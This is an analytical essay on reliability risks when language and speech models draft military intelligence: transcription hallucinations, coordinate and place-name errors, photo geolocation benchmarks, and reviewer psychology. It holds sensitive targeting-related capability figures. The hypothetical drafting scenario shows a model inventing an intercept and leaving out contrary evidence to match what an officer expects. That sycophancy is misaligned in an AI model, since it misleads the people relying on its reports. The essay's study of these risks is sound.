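Most analysts read intercepted calls as transcripts, and programs increasingly produce the first version. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is one widely used program. Like a chatbot, it writes one token at a time, but each token depends on the sound as well as the text so far. When the sound contains little information, as in a pause, the text so far can have too much influence, and the program continues with words that are likely to come next but may not have been spoken.

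*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared Whisper's transcripts with recordings of people with and without aphasia, a condition that makes it hard to speak. In a small share of cases, Whisper had added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often for speakers with aphasia, and the researchers linked it to longer stretches without speech. Many of the additions were harmful, including invented violence, false details about people and phrases that suggested a false authority. Whisper has changed since those tests, so their rates would be a poor guide to a system in use now.

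In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues looked more closely at how Whisper transcribes sounds that are not speech, and found that certain phrases recurred. They listed these phrases and used the list to clean the transcripts. This is an easy and sensible fix for stock phrases, but it would not remove an invented sentence that suits the conversation. Such a sentence could appear during static or silence, and a military radio net has plenty of both.

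Suppose a supply officer says, "The fuel will be there," static covers the next three seconds, and he then says, "Thursday." The transcript reads, "The fuel will be there before the attack on Thursday." The transcription model made up the words "before the attack." A reviewer could check the attack in the brigade's summary of 12 March against the transcript of the call, but here the false claim is in the transcript itself. A retrieval tool will quote the transcript accurately, and a check of the citation will find no error.

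Transcription errors can be found only by checking the recording, so a staff should keep the audio and put a time mark beside each line of the transcript. A linguist can then replay any doubtful passage. Software that detects speech can also flag words that the transcript places in a stretch of noise. A second transcription program is useful too, although it may share a weakness with the first, and a disagreement between them doesn't show which is right. Replaying every call would defeat the purpose of automation, but replaying the one sentence on which an attack warning rests takes less than a minute.

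### The Israeli model trained on intercepted Arabic

Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, has tried to solve the language problem with its own model. Based on a joint investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* describes a model trained on intercepted conversations. The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (6 March 2025) describes the training material as telephone calls and text messages from the occupied territories.

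Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, and one said its training data amounted to 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. An intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, also presented himself as the project's leader in a public lecture in 2024. This is good evidence that the project existed, but there is little evidence of how well the model performed, because it was still in training in the second half of 2024 and the reporters could not establish whether the army had begun to use it.

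Sayedoff said that existing models could handle only standard Arabic, the language of news and formal writing, not the spoken dialects. Phone calls between neighbours rarely appear on the internet, so even dull ones were valuable for training. The Jerusalem Post reported that the material included Lebanese as well as Palestinian dialects. Training on so much speech should help the model understand dialect better, though no published test measures by how much.

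It is less likely to make the model reliable about individuals. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company whose employees worked on the project as reservists, said that such a tool could tell an officer whether two people had ever met. This is close to the arbitrary facts that Kalai and colleagues describe. Most pairs of people in the intercepts will be mentioned together once or never, and no rule of grammar or geography reveals whether they met. A model answering from memory would therefore have to guess very often. It could instead retrieve the relevant calls first and base its answer on them, but the published accounts don't make clear which method Unit 8200 intended.

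Goshen conceded that the answers often make no sense, and warned against relying on them blindly. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch compared language models to "guessing machines" and feared that their guesses could incriminate people. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official now at Oxford, accepted that such tools might detect threats that people miss, but expected false connections and some serious mistakes. These predictions are reasonable, and the remarks about guessing fit the test results well, but +972 Magazine does not describe any statement that the new model invented.

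Some of the Israeli intelligence sources were less concerned about accuracy in the West Bank than about the number of arrests the tools made possible, since a vague suspicion can be enough to detain someone without trial. A hallucination may then never come to light, because nobody has to prove the claim in court. The army did not answer the reporters' specific questions. Its spokesperson said professionals led a "rigorous process" to ensure the greatest possible accuracy, but gave no details that an outsider could check.

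A more immediate concern is the smaller models that Unit 8200 already uses to transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew. +972 Magazine reports that commanders can read the results without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres. This saves time, but it removes the linguist who might have recognised two spellings of one name or replayed an unclear sentence.

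## Tests on coordinates and place names

To put a brigade on a map, a military staff might ask a language model to recall a town's coordinates, decide which of several towns with the same name a report means, convert a position from one format to another, or work out where a photograph was taken. Models do some of these jobs much better than others. The best ones now locate ordinary photographs about as well as expert players of a geography game. An older model moved a point from Somalia to France when it converted the coordinates to another format.

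### Latitude, longitude and the military grid

Latitude gives a point's distance north or south of the equator in degrees, and longitude gives its distance east or west of Greenwich. A degree of latitude is about 111 km. A degree of longitude shrinks towards the poles and is about 91 km at 34.5° north.

People write parts of a degree either in minutes, with 60 minutes to a degree, or in decimals, and the two are easy to confuse. 34°30′ is 34.50° in decimals, and anyone who copies it as 34.30° moves the point 22 km.

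NATO forces use the Military Grid Reference System (MGRS), which measures in metres. *Grid-Based Belief Propagation for Cooperative Localization* (2015) gives the example 10QCG12345678. "10Q" is a large zone of the globe, and "CG" is a square within it, 100 km wide. The first four digits, 1234, are the easting and mean that the point is 12.34 km east of the square's western edge. The last four, 5678, are the northing and mean that it is 56.78 km north of the southern edge. Eight digits identify a square 10 m wide.

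| Slip | How far the point moves |
|---|---|
| 34°30′ read as 34.30° | 22 km |
| Latitude 34.52° written as 34.25° | 30 km |
| 34.5° north written as 34.5° south | About 7,700 km |
| First digit of the easting off by one | 10 km |
| Second digit off by one | 1 km |
| Third digit off by one | 100 m |
| Fourth digit off by one | 10 m |
| Easting and northing swapped, giving 5678 1234 | 63 km |
| One letter of the square replaced by its neighbour | 100 km |

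Wrong coordinates are usually harder to spot than misspelled words because most are valid coordinates for somewhere else. MapTools' *MGRS Coordinates*, a guide to the system, advises against converting more than a few positions by hand, because a slip in the letter pair gives an error "with no visual clue". The largest errors are often the least dangerous because someone will notice if a tank brigade is placed in the wrong hemisphere. An error of between 100 m and 30 km is harder to notice because it probably leaves the brigade in the right country and perhaps on the right road.

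Units that all work in the same 100 km square may leave out the letters to save time. The remaining digits match a point in every such square on Earth, so a model that reads the report has to infer the letters from context.

### Coordinates from memory

A model handles a number as text. It may split "34.5207" into the tokens "34", ".", "520" and "7", and it can write them without working out which location they refer to. The latitudes 34.01° and 43.01° look alike but are 1,000 km apart, while 33.99° and 34.01° are only 2 km apart. Handling numbers as text probably makes swapped digits more likely, though this effect is hard to separate from missing information about where a town is.

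*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) is the broadest test of what models know about coordinates, covering 14 models and 17 kinds of task. The models had no tools, and the researchers turned extended reasoning down or off for most of them. One task gave a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude. On average, the models came within 0.1° (at most 11 km) 8 per cent of the time, and the best model did so 12 per cent of the time. Some of the city names were ambiguous. For example, one question was about a San Diego at 10.3° north, a latitude that rules out the one in California.

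The models did little better on the reverse task, naming the city at given coordinates. They named the right city between 1 and 23 per cent of the time, and the right country between 59 and 97 per cent. The city scoring is somewhat strict, because the test treats each city as a single point and gives no credit for naming a neighbouring one. Even so, a military staff needs a much more precise location than the country.

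The models named 14.7 per cent of cities correctly in North America and 11 per cent in Western Europe, but 5 per cent in the Middle East, 4.5 per cent in Africa and 2.6 per cent in South Asia. Their accuracy at calculating distances varied much less between regions, so the gap comes mainly from what their training data contained about each place. All the cities had more than 15,000 people, and the models would presumably do worse on villages.

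When the models were wrong, they often named a larger city nearby. Given the coordinates of Villanueva in Colombia, GPT-4.1 answered Maicao, in the same province. (Truong and colleagues put Maicao 50 km away, but on a map the two towns are more than 100 km apart, so people get distances wrong too.)

These models date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well get more right. But a reader still could not tell from a coordinate how reliable it is. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly asked models for the position of one monument in Innsbruck to six decimal places, which implies an accuracy of about 10 cm. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers differed from one another by only about 15 to 20 m, but on average they were 316 m too far north. Repeating a question is a common way to find out whether a model is guessing, but here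 it would have made the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Models also omit minus signs, which mark south and west. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) found this error in models from several families, though less often in larger models and in those given looked-up coordinates for the places mentioned. A missing sign usually moves the point thousands of kilometres, but the shift can be small near the equator or the Greenwich meridian. For example, a house in London at 0.1° west moves only 14 km, to another part of London or its suburbs.

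### Places that share a name

GeoNames is a free gazetteer, a reference list of places and their locations. Truong and colleagues found 847 names in it that are each shared by at least four cities. Springfield, for example, is shared by 34. They gave the models the coordinates of one such city and asked which of four namesakes it was. The average score was 99.5 per cent, but the models needed only a rough idea of the location because the options were in different countries or regions. Military staffs also rarely need to ask which city it is when they already have the coordinates.

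Identifying a place is harder when a model has only a sentence to go on. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on sentences from English reports on disasters and conflicts, which resemble intelligence reports more than a quiz does. The agent read each place name in context, searched GeoNames and chose an entry. The paper compared it with an older rule-based program on 969 place names from 47 documents.

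When the agent chose an entry, it was exactly the right one 88 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the older program, and the agent also found more of the places. The test counted any answer within 161 km as correct, a margin better suited to mapping world hunger than to mapping a front line. Even with that margin, the agent's error rate was about 25 per cent in Africa and 24 per cent in Asia, compared with 6 per cent in the Americas.

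Both systems made errors that pointed to real places. The older program placed "central Mediterranean" in Davao in the Philippines, perhaps because GeoNames lists "central" as another name for that city, and matched "Dar-fur" to Dar es Salaam in Tanzania. The agent did better with Darfur but chose North Darfur, which is only part of the region. It also matched "eastern South Sudan" to the state of Eastern Equatoria, which is more specific than the report.

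The Davao error shows a drawback of adding more spellings to a gazetteer. The Syrian town of al-Qusayr and the Egyptian port of El Quseir, more than 900 km apart, have the same name in Arabic, but a search for one English spelling may miss the other. If the gazetteer lists every variant, the search will return both places, and somebody must then choose between them.

Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, tested whether the embeddings that many retrieval tools rely on could replace a gazetteer's structure. In a search for descriptions of places related to Australia, one program ranked Austria and Nelson, New Zealand, above every major Australian city. Searching by continent, then country, then province reduced the large errors but helped little with exact locations. They concluded that gazetteers are still indispensable. They tested small search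 programs, not chatbots, but a chatbot that relies on such a search will receive reports on the wrong town whenever the search picks the wrong town.

### Converting between formats

Converting coordinates between decimals and degrees, minutes and seconds should be the safest of the four tasks, because it needs no knowledge of the world and has one right answer. The models tested by Truong and colleagues scored about 88 per cent on it. Most of the failures they examined were trivial, such as 30.43 seconds when the expected answer was 30.4.

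GPT-4.1 converted the coordinates of a point in Somalia, at 2.4° north, 43.0° east, and got every digit right but swapped the letters N and E. Truong and colleagues call the result invalid because a latitude cannot be east. But a reader or program that goes by the letters and ignores the order will get a valid point in southern France, about 6,000 km away.

Converting to metres is much harder. The test used two systems, including Universal Transverse Mercator (UTM), the grid on which MGRS is based, and scores ranged from 4 per cent for a small model to 91 per cent for GPT-5.1. Asked for the UTM position of Ngong in Kenya, GPT-4.1 gave a northing of 985,045 m instead of 9,850,361 m. In that zone, the incorrect northing falls in Antarctica, so anyone who plots it will see the mistake. The easting was also wrong, by 25 km. That error alone would have put the point near Nairobi's main airport,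 and a quick look at a map would not have revealed it.

*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on thousands of geographical questions, some of which asked for cell codes from H3 and S2, two other systems that divide the globe into a grid. In one version of the test, the models were given the correct facts and could run their own code. They answered 94 per cent of the questions about coordinates, but only 13 per cent of those about grid codes. None of the four was among the strongest models of the time, and the test did not include MGRS. The results still suggest that giving a model the right position is not enough if it has to devise the conversion itself.

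A language model rarely needs to convert coordinates itself. Ordinary mapping software has done this for years, and Safe Software's *FME Transformers* describes a component that turns latitude and longitude into MGRS codes. An agent should pass the numbers to such a program and copy back the result. The remaining risk is a copying error, which another program can catch by comparing the copy with the original.

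Models can be very good at the arithmetic too. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9 per cent on both distances and bearings without tools. But a converter takes almost no computing power, so it makes little sense to accept even a small error rate from a model.

### Locating photographs

Recent progress is clearest in locating photographs. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested models on 6,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, without web search or other tools. The median error is the distance from the true location within which half of the guesses fall.

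| Model | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

For comparison, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where street images were taken, have a median error of 151 km. Anthropic concluded that the best models were approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. The company acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because the players saw different pictures and could look around in them. An intelligence analyst who can spend a day comparing rooftops with satellite images would also be much harder to beat than someone playing a game.

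The median error also does not show how often a model comes close to the true location, which matters most to a targeting staff. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 gets within 1 km far more often. Even Mythos Preview was off by more than 1 km on about three quarters of the photographs.

Bellingcat, an investigative group known for locating photographs from wars, ran a smaller but stricter trial. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) used 52 photographs that had never been online, so no model could have seen them, and asked for one set of coordinates for each. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 within 1 km of the correct location, and the best put more than half within 25 km. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 Argon did best, but no model came close to finding the exact spot every time.

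Postma and Ramalho list only a few refusals and failures. One commercial tool declined four of the photographs and Mistral Large 4 declined one, but most of the models gave coordinates for every photograph. A staff that received these answers would have had a full set of precise positions. Many would have been wrong by tens or hundreds of kilometres, and the staff could not have told which ones from the coordinates alone.

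Some of the errors again come from shared names. One of Anthropic's photographs showed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. Mythos 5 placed it correctly, but Sonnet 5 chose Wellington because of a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Opus 5 considered the same New Zealand pub but settled on Melbourne. A name on a sign is normally the best clue in a picture, so it can outweigh the others.

Accuracy also falls quickly as the required distance shrinks. In *DisasterTD* (2026), a system for locating social media posts about disasters placed 47 per cent of them within 1 km of the correct location but only 28 per cent within 50 m, before a further step that matched the pictures to maps. Accuracy to within 1 km is excellent for choosing which satellite images to examine, but an error of even 50 m is too large for telling a headquarters from the clinic across the road. For now, it makes sense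 to use the model to narrow the search and have a person match the buildings.

### What mechanical checks catch

Software can run three checks that need no judgement and take less than a second. It can look up the place name in a gazetteer and compare the listed position with the one in the draft. It can repeat any coordinate conversion from the original figures. It can also plot the point on a map and flag it if it falls in the sea or outside the area of operations.

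| Error in the draft | Gazetteer lookup | Repeated conversion | Plot on a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented village | Usually catches it | Misses it | May catch it |
| 34°30′ copied as 34.30° | Catches it if the draft names the place | Catches it | May catch it |
| Third easting digit off by one | Misses it | Catches it if the source gives the position | Usually misses it |
| Real town, but the wrong one of that name | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it |
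| Right place, outdated report | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last row includes errors like the one reported at Minab.

Checking place names against a gazetteer can also raise false alarms, because gazetteers omit many real places, such as hills, farms and crossroads named by soldiers. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) notes that relatively few studies have tried to locate such places. A missing entry is therefore a reason to check the source report, but it doesn't prove that the model invented the place.

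Using several reference lists helps somewhat. *Subnational Geocoding of Global Disasters Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o cleans up place names, software looks them up in several sources, and agreement between the sources raises a reliability score. Agreement is good evidence of where a town is, but it is little evidence that the report refers to that town.

Looking up a place name can introduce an error even when the software works correctly. Gazetteers typically give one point for a whole town, often somewhere near the centre. If a report says only that a headquarters is "in Torvin", and an agent looks up Torvin and writes an eight-figure grid reference, the draft gives the headquarters' position to within 10 m, which the report doesn't support. The agent should write the name of the town or give a reference with fewer digits.

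Choosing the wrong town is the hardest error to catch. Suppose the imaginary country has two Torvins, a village 15 km from Kessen with a sawmill and a larger railway town 140 km to the south. The report of 9 March says that the 9th Rifle Brigade's headquarters has moved to the sawmill at Torvin, but the model picks the railway town because it appears in far more documents. The error passes all three checks because the railway town exists, the grid reference is correct for it, and the map shows it in enemy territory.

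Software could still count the entries for Torvin and, if there is more than one, reject a position until someone records why they chose it. It could also compare the new position with the last one and flag that the headquarters appears to have moved 150 km in a morning. Neither check would identify the right Torvin, but both would send an analyst back to the report, where the word "sawmill" is a good clue.

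## Experiments on why reviewers accept plausible false reports

The word "sawmill" helps only a reviewer who doubts the draft enough to open the original report. Psychologists have studied for decades why people believe statements they could have questioned. Their experiments suggest that having time to read is not enough to make people question a statement. Even careful readers question a claim less when it sounds familiar or fits what they expect.

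Hardly any of this research involved real analysts checking drafts written by AI. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated" safeguard. It cites only one directly relevant experiment, in which ten expert reviewers judged fake cyber threat reports to be genuine as often as real ones. The result is alarming, but the sample was tiny, and the fakes were meant to deceive, unlike a model's accidental errors. The other evidence comes from related tasks.

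### Easy reading and repetition

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in a text, and people may treat that ease as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this by changing only the colour of the letters. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background. Blue and red letters were easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue ones were harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones somewhat more often.

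The difference was tiny, about 0.13 standard deviations, and may not be real. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) found that colour contrast had no effect on truth judgments in two online experiments, although people read the high-contrast statements faster. When they pooled their results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought. So legible type is a poor explanation for why an officer accepts a false report. These experiments also did not compare smooth prose with clumsy prose, which would be closer to what a language model changes.

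The evidence on repetition is much stronger. People find a statement easier to process the second time, and they rate it as truer than a new one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for small studies, which tend to report larger effects, the average difference was 0.37 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement roughly 60 per cent of the time. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements about as much as those of true ones, and paraphrases had as large an effect as exact repeats. Earlier experiments had found the effect even in people who knew the relevant facts or were offered a reward for accuracy.

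Repetition is hard to avoid in staff work, where one claim may appear in a summary, an estimate and an annex. The effect of repetition depends a good deal on what people do when they first read a statement.

| Circumstances of the first reading | Average effect of repetition, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People simply read or listened | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task | 0.42 |
| People judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 |
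| No general warning about false statements | 0.44 |
| A general warning that some statements were false | 0.34 |
| No sign of whether this statement was true | 0.43 |
| A sign that this statement was false | −0.18 |

When people had to judge the truth of each statement at first reading, the effect almost vanished, though the protection seems to fade after about two days. A general warning made no significant difference once Ye and colleagues had allowed for other differences between the studies. Signs that a particular statement was false did help, and on average people believed those statements less than new ones. Feedback and warnings about a particular source worked well. Labels had no reliable effect, but there were only five results on them. A banner reading "AI output may contain errors" resembles the general warning, so it would probably do little for a reviewer.

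People can also learn to distrust fluency. In the *Reversing the Truth Effect* experiments, some participants went through a training phase in which easy-to-read statements tended to be false. Afterwards they rated fluent statements as less true. This held even when the training used colour to make statements easier to read and the later test used repetition. The proposed explanation is that people rely on ease of reading because it has usually been a fair guide to truth.

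In a headquarters, polished writing was also a fair sign of a reliable report, until language models could produce it without the work that used to go into it. Supervisors could presumably learn to stop trusting polish, but they would need to find out which polished drafts were wrong, and an intelligence staff may learn that months later or never.

### Evidence that fits what the reader believes

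After the event, inspectors found confirmation bias in the Birmingham police. Experiments can measure it more directly, because the researchers control the evidence. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave US Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario. Working in pairs, the analysts chose which of three routes the enemy was most likely to attack along and stated their confidence. They then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral.

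The evidence was so evenly balanced that the analysts had no good reason to become more confident, but they generally did. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but gave it less weight than a supporting one. They often called such a report neutral, and sometimes suspected enemy deception. Suspecting deception is sensible in war, but not if analysts suspect only the reports that contradict their choice.

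In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues repeated the idea with a different problem and tested a remedy called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each explanation, marks how far each piece supports or contradicts each explanation, and concentrates on the contradictions.

The 24 participants worked for a research company, and 12 of them had been intelligence analysts. They had to explain the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause investigators never settled. The possible causes were powder bags rammed in too hard, a static spark, and a device planted by a sailor. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three explanations after each round. The researchers then calculated how closely each person's confidence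 in an explanation correlated with the support they saw for it in the next round. A correlation of zero would mean that earlier beliefs made no difference.

| Participants | Correlation without the method | Correlation with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Never intelligence analysts | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Former or current intelligence analysts | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The method helped the novices a great deal. The experienced analysts were less biased to start with, and the method made no significant difference to them. Each figure is based on only five or seven people, so a larger experiment might well show a different pattern.

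Participants rarely misjudged whether evidence supported or contradicted a hypothesis. Only 14 of 984 ratings had the opposite sign from the researchers' own. Almost all the bias was in how much weight people gave to evidence they had understood correctly. A reviewer who expects the 9th Rifle Brigade to attack eastwards will therefore probably see that a report of its engineers loading trains for the west counts against that expectation, but decide that it doesn't matter much.

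Neither experiment included a fabricated report, so they don't show how often analysts accept one. But analysts would presumably give a fabricated report that supported their view the same extra weight as a real one.

### Long explanations from language models

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied trust in text from three older models. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States a set of questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so many answers were wrong.

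Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one higher about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, were a better guide, and were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, which is not a meaningful difference.

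Most participants knew little about the topics. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. A signals analyst reading about signals should do better, but a planner reading three paragraphs on an enemy's radio procedures is in much the same position as these participants, and the length of the text is not good evidence that it was researched.

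### Trust and distrust of an AI adviser

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

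Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

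People changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The differences are fairly small, though, and the rates measure reliance rather than error, since they include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

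The same survey contains some evidence of distrust. People switched more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answer after 14 per cent of recommendations, compared with 23 per cent for the public group. In the easier rounds, where the right answer was visible, the public group followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials, and the cadets were less likely to do so.

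Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and exposure to AI helped, but accept that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task, and people who can do a task themselves have good reason to ignore bad advice about it. In the practice rounds, with no adviser, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public group identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The cadets were also about as reluctant to follow the human analyst as the AI, which fits this explanation better than one about AI training. If it is right, the best protection for a reviewer is to know the enemy brigade well.

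The cadets behaved almost the same whether or not they were told that the adviser was an AI, but they switched nearly twice as often when told that it had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as good judgement, which it would be in real life if the testing was sound, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier that advertises a drafting tool as thoroughly tested could make officers less careful in the same way. A label saying only that AI wrote a paragraph may not make them much more careful, though reviewers can still use it to decide where to start checking.

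Reviewers may be more likely to miss any given error when a model is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers get little practice in finding errors if a model is wrong only once in 200 claims. They could still miss fewer errors in total, since the model would make far fewer.

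Distrust can do harm too. Kahn and colleagues point out that the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct information from the ship's combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### How the effects combine in a draft

Language models often produce what a reader expects because expected words tend to be probable words. Nicholas Clark, a former special operations intelligence officer, gives an example in CTC Sentinel (2025). Google's AI tool described "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cat" as a pangram, a sentence containing every letter of the alphabet. The familiar version is a pangram, but replacing "dog" with "cat" removes the only "d" and "g". A reader who half remembers the original is unlikely to check the letters.

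Suppose a brigade's intelligence chief expects an attack and types, "Summarise the evidence that the 9th Rifle Brigade will attack eastwards." The model cites the fuel order and the tanks at Dorva, and adds an invented intercept about clearing a minefield. It leaves out the trains going west because he asked only for evidence of an attack. The paragraph has the usual headings, abbreviations and report numbers, so its form gives him no reason to doubt it. Because it agrees with what he already expects, he gives its evidence more weight than he would give to evidence against an attack. Two days later he reads the minefield claim again in the planners' estimate and finds it familiar.

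The chief may also take the draft as a second opinion, even though his question largely determined the answer. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* quotes a Princeton paper that found ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot worked much like "providing people with confirmatory evidence". The conversations made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. A human subordinate might also try to please the chief, but would be more likely to mention the trains and much less likely to invent an intercept.

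Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) suggests that senior officers may be at particular risk because the people around them already tend to tell them what they want to hear. This is one retired officer's opinion rather than an experimental result, but it is plausible.

Nobody seems to have measured all these effects together in a staff draft, so it would be wrong to add up the separate figures. The combined effect also applies only to believable claims. Repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable, and reviewers would catch a draft that put the brigade in Portugal. The errors most likely to survive review are ordinary ones, such as a wrong football fixture or the wrong date for a river crossing.

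### Remedies for reviewers

Reading the sources before the draft is probably the best precaution, though the support is indirect. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, repetition had much less effect when people judged truth at first reading. In the aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before they heard the advice, and usually kept that answer afterward. But no group heard the advice first, so the results don't show how much the order mattered.

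The US Army analysts also committed themselves early and then favoured their own choice, which is a reason for some caution. A reviewer who has already settled on an attack may resist a correct draft as stubbornly as a false one. It would be better to take notes on each source without drawing an overall conclusion, and then compare the notes with the draft.

Checking sources after reading the draft can work as well if the reviewer has to open every one. For *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), language models wrote most of the prose, and each coauthor then checked every reference. Human reviewers found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and papers that did not exist. It's impossible to tell how many errors they missed, but they had a much clearer task than a supervisor asked whether a draft looks sound.

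*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that such review defeats the purpose of the tool. A person can supervise a narrow program by judging whether its result makes sense in a wider context. When a model does the analysis itself, a proper check means redoing much of it, so the model no longer saves time. This is a good argument against promising both full automation and full oversight, but a weaker one against checking the two or three claims on which a decision rests, since opening one intercept takes a few minutes even if the model read 500. But such a check will not reveal what the model left out, so somebody also has to search for contrary evidence.

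The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that people are naturally good at finding reasons for an explanation they favour, but can produce contrary reasons if required. Analysis of competing hypotheses is a formal way of doing this, but Cheikes and colleagues found that it helped only novices. They also cite an earlier test in which it helped intelligence analysts with one problem but not with another. The method seems worth teaching to new analysts, but there is little reason to expect it to help experienced ones. A staff can also ask the model for the case against its own conclusion, which takes seconds, but the model may invent evidence for that side too.

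In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were much less confident when a language model's explanation began "I am not sure". In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, probably because they didn't know enough to correct the model. A warning is more useful to an analyst who can check the source.

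The warning has to be reliable, though. Chatbots don't usually display their internal probabilities, and the confidence they express in words is a poorer guide to accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A staff that used stated confidence to decide which claims to check would waste time on easy facts and might accept a bad judgement about enemy intentions.

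*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a short course made analysts better at telling AI-generated images from photographs, and that they mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. Before the course they were no better at this than the public, so experience in intelligence evidently doesn't make people good at recognising AI-generated material. The course taught analysts to look for recurring visual flaws, but a sentence about an invented prisoner need not contain any flaw, so a course on text would do better to have them practise tracing claims to their sources.

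A staff could also plant known errors in drafts to keep reviewers alert. Airport security software does something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. No one seems to have published a test of this with people who review AI-written intelligence, so its value for them is unknown. Planted errors would at least give reviewers prompt feedback, which they rarely get on real errors.

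Planting errors would also give a rough measure of how well the review works. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 70 per cent. If the same reviewer finds seven real errors, there were probably about ten, and about three are still in the drafts. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, so they should include a misread intercept and a wrong Torvin as well as invented report numbers. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before the drafts go out, or the exercise will itself circulate false intelligence.

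## The NATO grading scale applied to claims written by AI

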